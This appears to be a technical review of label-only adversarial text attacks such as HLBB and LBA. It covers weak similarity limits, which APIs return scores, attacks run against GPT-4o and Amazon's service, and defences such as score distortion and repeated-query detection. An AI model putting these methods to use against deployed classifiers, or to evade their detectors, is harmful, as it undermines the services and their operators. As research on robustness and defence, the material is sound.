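On AG News, GPT-4o identified the topic of 79.0% of HLBB's texts but rated only 9.7% as fully understandable. Keeping the label is a much weaker requirement than keeping the meaning, because a few remaining words about a football match can identify a sports story even if readers can't tell who won.

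A model can judge far more texts than volunteers can, and it applies the same instructions to every attack. Its label judgements for HLBB were also close to the human ones, at 60.6% for the model and 62.8% for the volunteers on MR, and 61.0% and 64.4% on IMDB. However, the volunteers saw texts made with larger budgets.

But these attacks can also mislead GPT-4o, as they did when Guo and colleagues attacked it directly. If GPT-4o gives an altered text a new label, the meaning may have changed, or the swaps may have misled GPT-4o as well as BERT. The comprehension figures are even harder to interpret, because Guo and colleagues report none for the original texts, and because a model's report that it understands a text does not test whether it does.

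### Why one decisive word can barely change the score

A simple encoder shows the problem. Suppose that it represents a text by the average of its word vectors, which all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. An attack replaces k of the n words, and each new vector has a cosine of r with the one it replaces and is at right angles to all the others. The similarity score is then

1 − (k/n)(1 − r).

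| Change to the text | 20 words | 215 words |
|---|---|---|
| One close synonym (r = 0.8) | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| One unrelated word (r = 0) | 0.950 | 0.995 |
| Two unrelated words | 0.900 | 0.991 |

A minimum score of 0.9 would allow two unrelated words in a 20-word sentence and 21 in a 215-word review. The formula gives every word equal weight, but the sentiment of a review can depend on one word, such as "hardly". Real encoders combine words in more complex ways and can give some words more weight than others. However, Chiang and Lee (2022) point out in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that most encoders aren't trained to tell apart sentences that share nearly all their words.

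Chiang and Lee tested whether similarity scores track meaning by replacing one to ten words in AG News texts with words of a single type, such as synonyms or antonyms. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, which HLBB also uses, antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Random common words left the score at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks often set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. These scores compare only the words around a replacement, and comparing whole texts gave even higher scores. Other encoders behaved similarly.

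An attack can also target the encoder directly. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, replaced words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score high. "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down" with a score of 0.93. The victim model correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, but an ordinary attack would have counted the change as an error.

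Morris still considers the encoder useful. At any given threshold, synonym attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks on the encoder, which suggests that most successes are real errors by the classifier. But his antonym attacks had to change at least three words, so they don't measure how often a single swap like "hardly" to "just" passes the threshold.

A high minimum score doesn't ensure sensible English either. In the OASIS experiments, Chen and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.9 and accepted a review beginning "smoothly speaking we're in all of me territory again". They also rejected "roughly are now two signs" and then accepted "coldly are now two signs". The rest of the sentence, as printed, is the same in both versions, so the similarity limit seems to have excluded one opening and allowed another that is equally meaningless.

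### Why choosing the highest score makes this worse

Besides requiring a minimum score, HLBB compares up to 50 replacements and takes the one with the highest score, which favours replacements whose scores are too high. Suppose that the correct score for all 50 replacements is 0.80 and that the encoder's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 50 scores would then average about 0.87, although that replacement is no better than the others.

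Most of the candidate words may also be poor replacements. Chiang and Lee examined the 30 nearest neighbours of words that Jin's attack had replaced, using the counter-fitted vectors that HLBB also uses. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, according to WordNet. Another 1.01 were synonyms in a different sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word, and 27.22 were none of these. WordNet is a strict standard, since a word it doesn't list as a synonym can still fit a sentence, but good replacements seem to be rare.

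The requirement to flip the label adds a second bias. A good classifier should usually keep its label when a swap is harmless and change it when the sentiment changes. Discarding every text that keeps the label therefore removes many harmless swaps. Among the remaining texts, those whose meaning changed score highest when the encoder has missed the change.

Restoring an original word is much safer than choosing a new one, because it removes a difference between the texts even when the encoder misjudges their similarity. TextHacker's count of changed words also avoids the encoder's errors, but it penalizes replacing "hardly" with "just" the same as any harmless swap.

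### Stricter limits

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set higher thresholds. They required a cosine of at least 0.9 between the vectors of the old and new words and at least 0.98 between the vectors of the whole texts, and they added a grammar checker. These limits raised the rating for preserved meaning in Jin's attack from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR and from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB. They also lowered the attack's success rate against BERT, some more than others.

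| Limits on Jin's attack | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| All three stricter limits | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Without the whole-text threshold | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% |
| Without the word threshold | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| Without the grammar checker | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% |

The word threshold makes the biggest difference. On IMDB, removing it brings the success rate back to its original level, even with a whole-text threshold of 0.98. The simple formula predicts this, because one bad swap hardly affects the score of a long review.

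A better search recovers little of the loss. With the same strict limits, the genetic search from the 2018 attack succeeded on 12.0% of MR texts, down from 95.0% with Jin's original limits. Its texts were rated 4.11, so a genetic attack can produce texts that people accept, but only for a small share of the originals.

HLBB sets no minimum similarity for its 50 neighbours, so a word threshold of 0.9 would leave it with far fewer replacements. This would affect the first stage most, because its random swaps would flip fewer labels. An attacker could leave the first stage unchanged by applying a whole-text threshold only to the final result. But the 0.98 threshold doesn't carry over directly, because Morris and colleagues measured it with a BERT-based encoder instead of the Universal Sentence Encoder.

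Changing the encoder requires no extra queries, since it runs on the attacker's own computer. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation with human similarity ratings of 0.865 for a BERT model trained to measure similarity, compared with 0.782 for the Universal Sentence Encoder. But an encoder with a better overall correlation may still give a high score when one decisive word has changed. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, had outperformed sentence encoders on other tasks, yet Morris found it a less reliable safeguard in all nine of his comparisons. Chiang and Lee suggest encoders trained to detect small differences, such as DiffCSE, but they don't test whether using one in an attack produces better texts.

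### Adding grammar and fluency

Similarity has a weight of only 0.25 in LBA's quality score. The other weights are 0.50 for changing fewer words, 0.15 for grammar and 0.10 for fluency, measured by perplexity. The grammar term is 0 if the new text has more grammatical errors than the current one and 1 otherwise.

Under these weights, a single new grammatical error lowers the score by 0.15, as much as a fall of 0.60 in similarity. An antonym in the correct form can therefore score higher than a synonym in the wrong form. The antonym would lose very little similarity because the encoder barely distinguishes it from a synonym.

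The grammar term also depends on LanguageTool, a rule-based checker that misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, LanguageTool found an average of only 0.97 errors per text. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, it found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people reported new errors in 40.6%.

The extra terms don't lower LBA's success rate, which depends on initialisation, but they do make its edits larger. With equal weights, LBA changed 14.2% of words on MR and the texts had a perplexity of 228. Giving grammar and fluency 80% of the weight lowered the perplexity to 189 but raised the share of changed words to 15.5%. With the chosen weights, LBA changed 12.4% of words and the perplexity was 207.

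LBA's texts did better than HLBB's with both the volunteers and GPT-4o, but LBA also changed far fewer words, so the comparison can't show how much the grammar and fluency terms helped. Those terms don't prevent absurd substitutions. In one restaurant review, LBA replaced the "notch" in "top notch" with "buttocks", and Guo and colleagues present the result as an example of superior similarity and fluency.

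Another approach keeps the search unchanged but changes what counts as a success. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" success rate, which counts only texts whose meaning human annotators consider unchanged. The volunteers' labels can be used to estimate this rate roughly for the 2026 experiments. On IMDB, the attacks changed the classifier's label on 88.8% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Multiplying by the share that people labelled correctly reduces this to about 57% for HLBB and 80% for LBA. On MR, the rate falls from 93.6% to about 59% and 66%, respectively. These estimates are probably still too high, since a text can keep its label after its meaning has changed.

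## Evidence from deployed services and from hiding the scores

Researchers usually justify label-only attacks by arguing that deployed services hide their scores, as Guo and colleagues and *LimeAttack* do. Current documentation and developers' reports show that only some services hide them.

### What services return

Amazon Comprehend, a text-analysis service, returns a sentiment label along with confidence scores for all four classes: positive, negative, neutral and mixed, according to AWS's *DetectSentiment* reference page. The page's example response for "Today is my birthday, I am so happy" is 98.7% positive, 0.9% neutral, 0.3% mixed and 0.1% negative. Commercial classifiers already differed in what they returned in 2020, when Zang and colleagues got scores from Microsoft Azure but only labels from Meaning Cloud.

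A language model used as a classifier generates its label as text, such as the word "positive". The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some interfaces return the logarithms of these probabilities on request. If the label is a single token with a log-probability of −0.05, its probability is e^(−0.05), or about 95%. A score-based attack could use that number as a class probability.

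Whether OpenAI returns log-probabilities depends on the model. Its *Create chat completion* page states that support for request options can differ, particularly for newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer reports receiving log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but not from GPT-5 mini. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, other developers reported receiving them from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though some requests failed. They also quoted an error message that rules out log-probabilities for reasoning models.

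In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer turned reasoning off to get log probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for a 2026 model, lists five reasoning settings, from low to max, and none that turns reasoning off. If this model also provides log probabilities only with reasoning off, it returns only text. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a page on using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty, so Claude models return only text through that interface.

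Label-only access is therefore realistic for at least some current language models. Even if a reasoning model returned log-probabilities, they might not help an attack much, because the model's reasoning may already have determined the label before the model writes it. The label's probability can then be close to 100% even for a text that the model would classify differently on another run.

### Tests on live services

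Yu and colleagues tested three label-only attacks on Amazon's cloud sentiment service with 2,000 queries per text. Because of the cost, they used only 20 IMDB reviews.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity | Minutes per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 65% | 5.7% | 0.821 | 8.7 |
| TextHoaxer | 65% | 5.2% | 0.822 | 9.3 |
| TextHacker | 75% | 3.1% | 0.809 | 5.7 |

TextHacker's lead is two reviews, which could easily be chance. The more useful result is that HLBB works on a commercial classifier. Its success rate there was not far below the 77.0% it reached against BERT with the same budget, and it changed about 12 words in a review of average length.

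The service was probably Comprehend. If so, it would have returned scores, and the researchers chose not to use them. Comprehend has four classes, while IMDB has two. A review that praises the acting and criticises the plot could count as "mixed", so a change from "positive" to "mixed" is a less serious error than a change to "negative". In describing the test, Yu and colleagues don't explain how they counted such changes.

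*LimeAttack* tests two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a prompt but no training on the task. Before the attack, the models classified 82% and 92% of 100 MR sentences correctly. With 100 queries per text and at most 10% of words changed, the attack succeeded on 61% of the sentences against text-davinci-003 and 25% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the five language models tested, the more accurate ones generally resisted the attack better.

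These success rates may be too high. The formula in *LimeAttack* divides the number of misclassified altered texts by the total number of texts, which could include some that the model got wrong before they were altered. In that case, the attack flipped only 43 of the first model's 82 correct answers (52%) and 17 of the second model's 92 (18%).

### GPT-4o as victim

Guo and colleagues attacked a model they call GPT-4o, using 500 texts each from the MR and Yelp test sets. Random swaps changed its label on 71.68% of MR sentences with 50 queries and on 50.74% of Yelp reviews with 200. With the same budgets, they changed BERT's label on 90.7% of MR sentences and 97.1% of Yelp reviews. The four attacks again all started with these random swaps and differed only in how far they then reduced the edits.

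| Attack | MR: words changed | MR: similarity | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 32.6% | 0.662 | 33.1% | 0.694 |
| LeapAttack | 33.2% | 0.658 | 34.6% | 0.686 |
| HQA-Attack | 31.8% | 0.681 | 31.4% | 0.713 |
| LBA | 19.8% | 0.786 | 22.3% | 0.773 |

These are large edits. Even LBA changed about 34 words in a Yelp review of average length, compared with about 12 when it attacked BERT. The experiment didn't include HLBB. The closest substitute, HQA-Attack, also maximises similarity, and it changed nearly a third of the words.

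Many of the sentences that changed GPT-4o's answer may no longer have had their original sentiment. The volunteers didn't label any of them, but they mislabelled about 30% of the MR sentences that LBA had produced against BERT, where the edits were smaller. They might well have mislabelled a larger share of the GPT-4o sentences.

Another possible problem is randomness in the model's answers. Guo and colleagues report a low-randomness setting for the two language models they ran themselves, but no setting for GPT-4o. If a model gives a borderline sentence the wrong label 2% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong label in 50 identical queries is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. An attack that stops at the first wrong label would count that label as a success even if its swaps had no effect. Sending the unaltered text the same number of times would show how many flips happen by chance.

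The paper also doesn't make clear which model was tested. It reports results for GPT-4o but gives the model's full name as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", which describes a text-to-speech version of GPT-4o mini that would return audio instead of a category. The victim could have been GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or something else, so these results are best read as applying to an unidentified model from the GPT-4o family.

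That family is old by current standards. OpenAI's list of models includes versions of GPT-4o dated August and November 2024, and OpenAI has announced an August 2026 shutdown date for the much newer chat versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3. The two models in the *LimeAttack* test are older than GPT-4o. Neither study includes a model from the GPT-5 or GPT-6 series, so their success rates may not apply to those models. Newer models often reason before they answer, and reasoning made a small model harder to attack in the experiment by Liang and colleagues.

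### What hiding the scores protects

When a service returns only labels, the 2018 genetic attack loses its fitness function and Jin's attack loses its word ranking. Losing the scores is a substantial obstacle to attacking image classifiers. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) states that strong score-based attacks can succeed within dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands.

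The obstacle is much smaller for text. Random synonym swaps often flip the label within 50 queries, and only reducing the edits takes longer.

Hiding the scores also makes a model less useful to ordinary users. The developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted to use log-probabilities to measure confidence in classification labels, but received an empty list whenever the model had to follow a fixed output format.

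### Defences that distort the scores

Some defences keep returning scores but make them misleading. The one that Dashtbani and colleagues propose works on the logits, the numbers that a classifier computes for each class before it converts them to probabilities. For every query, the defence draws a random positive number m and multiplies all the logits by it. With two classes, the more likely one then gets a probability of

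1 / (1 + e^(−mg)),

where g is the gap between the two logits.

Suppose an attack on a positive review compares two altered versions, with gaps of 2 and 1. Without the defence, their probabilities of "positive" are 88% and 73%, so the attack would keep the second. If the defence draws m = 0.5 for the first version and m = 3 for the second, the attacker sees 73% and 95% and wrongly keeps the first. Both versions still get the label "positive", because multiplying by a positive number can't change which logit is larger.

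Dashtbani and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with up to 10,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, a strong score-based attack succeeded on every image that an undefended network classified correctly. Its success rate fell to 59.9% when m ranged from 0.5 to 10, and to 43.1% when m ranged from 0.5 to 1,000.

An attacker can partly cancel the randomness by repeating each query and averaging the scores. In a separate test, averaging ten queries raised the success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% with the narrow range and from 36.3% to 42.5% with the wide one. The wide range also makes the scores nearly useless to everyone else, so the service comes close to returning only a label. If the true probability is 52.5%, for example, the user sees a score above 99.99% about nine times out of ten.

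Averaging doesn't help against the defence that Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, propose, because it distorts the scores by a fixed rule. It alters the margin, which is the difference between the two highest scores. The rule divides all possible margins into intervals of width τ. For a margin that lies a distance r above the start b of its interval, the defence reports one of two values:

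b + hτ + (1 − h)r or b + hτ − hr,

where h is a constant between 0 and 1. Each interval contains many narrow bands, and the band that contains the margin determines which formula applies. Under the first formula, a smaller true margin looks smaller. Under the second, it looks larger. The attacker can't tell which one produced a given score.

With the values that Fu and colleagues use in an illustration (τ = 8 and h = 0.3), three candidates could look like this:

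| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.80 |
| 1.2 | 3.24 |
| 0.4 | 2.28 |

The third candidate is the closest to flipping the label, but an attack that minimizes the reported margin would select the first. All the reported margins are positive, so the label stays the same.

Fu and colleagues designed this rule after defeating an earlier defence, AAA, whose reported margin rises and falls in smooth waves. Their attack alternated between lowering and raising the reported margin, and it cut the defended classifier's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fixed rule, which changes the probabilities so that the direction an attacker infers from them points away from the one that would cause an error. The experiments on all three defences use only image classifiers.

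None of these three defences can affect HLBB, because they all preserve the label, which is the only output HLBB uses. A run with the same random choices will therefore make the same queries, keep the same candidates and return the same text. The same reasoning applies to images. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not effective against label-only attacks, and Fu and colleagues write that theirs "neither helps nor harms defense" in that setting.

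A defence can only hinder a label-only search by changing some of the labels the classifier returns or refusing some of the queries. Training can change these labels. In *LimeAttack*'s experiments on SNLI with 100 queries, HLBB succeeded on 24.9% of texts against an ordinary BERT model. Two training methods designed to resist synonym swaps lowered this to 20.6% and 13.2%.

### Detecting repeated queries

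A service can also look for signs of an attack in the queries themselves. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) observes that an attacker has to submit many nearly identical images, while ordinary users rarely do. Its system computes a set of short codes, called hashes, from randomised samples of each image. Similar images share many hashes, so the system flags a new image as part of an attack when it shares enough of them with an earlier one.

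Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five attacks, including some that use only labels. These attacks typically needed thousands of queries, but Blacklight flagged most of them within the first two to six. Boundary Attack took longer to detect, though still fewer than 40 queries on average, because it starts from an image of a different class. When the system rejected every query it flagged, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%. Hiding or distorting the scores would not affect Blacklight, because it doesn't depend on what the classifier returns.

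The experiments cover only images, and Li and colleagues leave text to future work. HLBB's queries would also look alike. In the first pass of its reversion step, any two of the texts it submits differ in two words. That leaves 99% of the words identical in a 215-word review but only 75% in an eight-word sentence, so attacks on short texts may be harder to recognise. Ordinary users also submit similar texts, such as successive drafts or form letters, so text could cause more false alarms than photographs do.

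Detection is a stronger reason for small query budgets than the rate limits some papers cite. *LimeAttack* justifies its budget of 100 queries partly by noting that a free interface from the model-hosting company Hugging Face typically allows 200 calls per minute. Such a limit slows an attack but doesn't cap its total number of queries. A detector that rejects similar texts would cap the total, and Fu and colleagues expect this to make attackers value query efficiency over speed.

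If a detector for text worked as quickly as Blacklight does on images, it would catch an attack well before the attack had made 50 queries. HLBB can use six queries on random swaps in a 20-word sentence, so the detector might stop it before it had restored any of the original words. A looser query limit would still let most attacks change the label but leave fewer queries for reducing the edits, as happened with the smallest budgets in Guo and colleagues' attacks on BERT.
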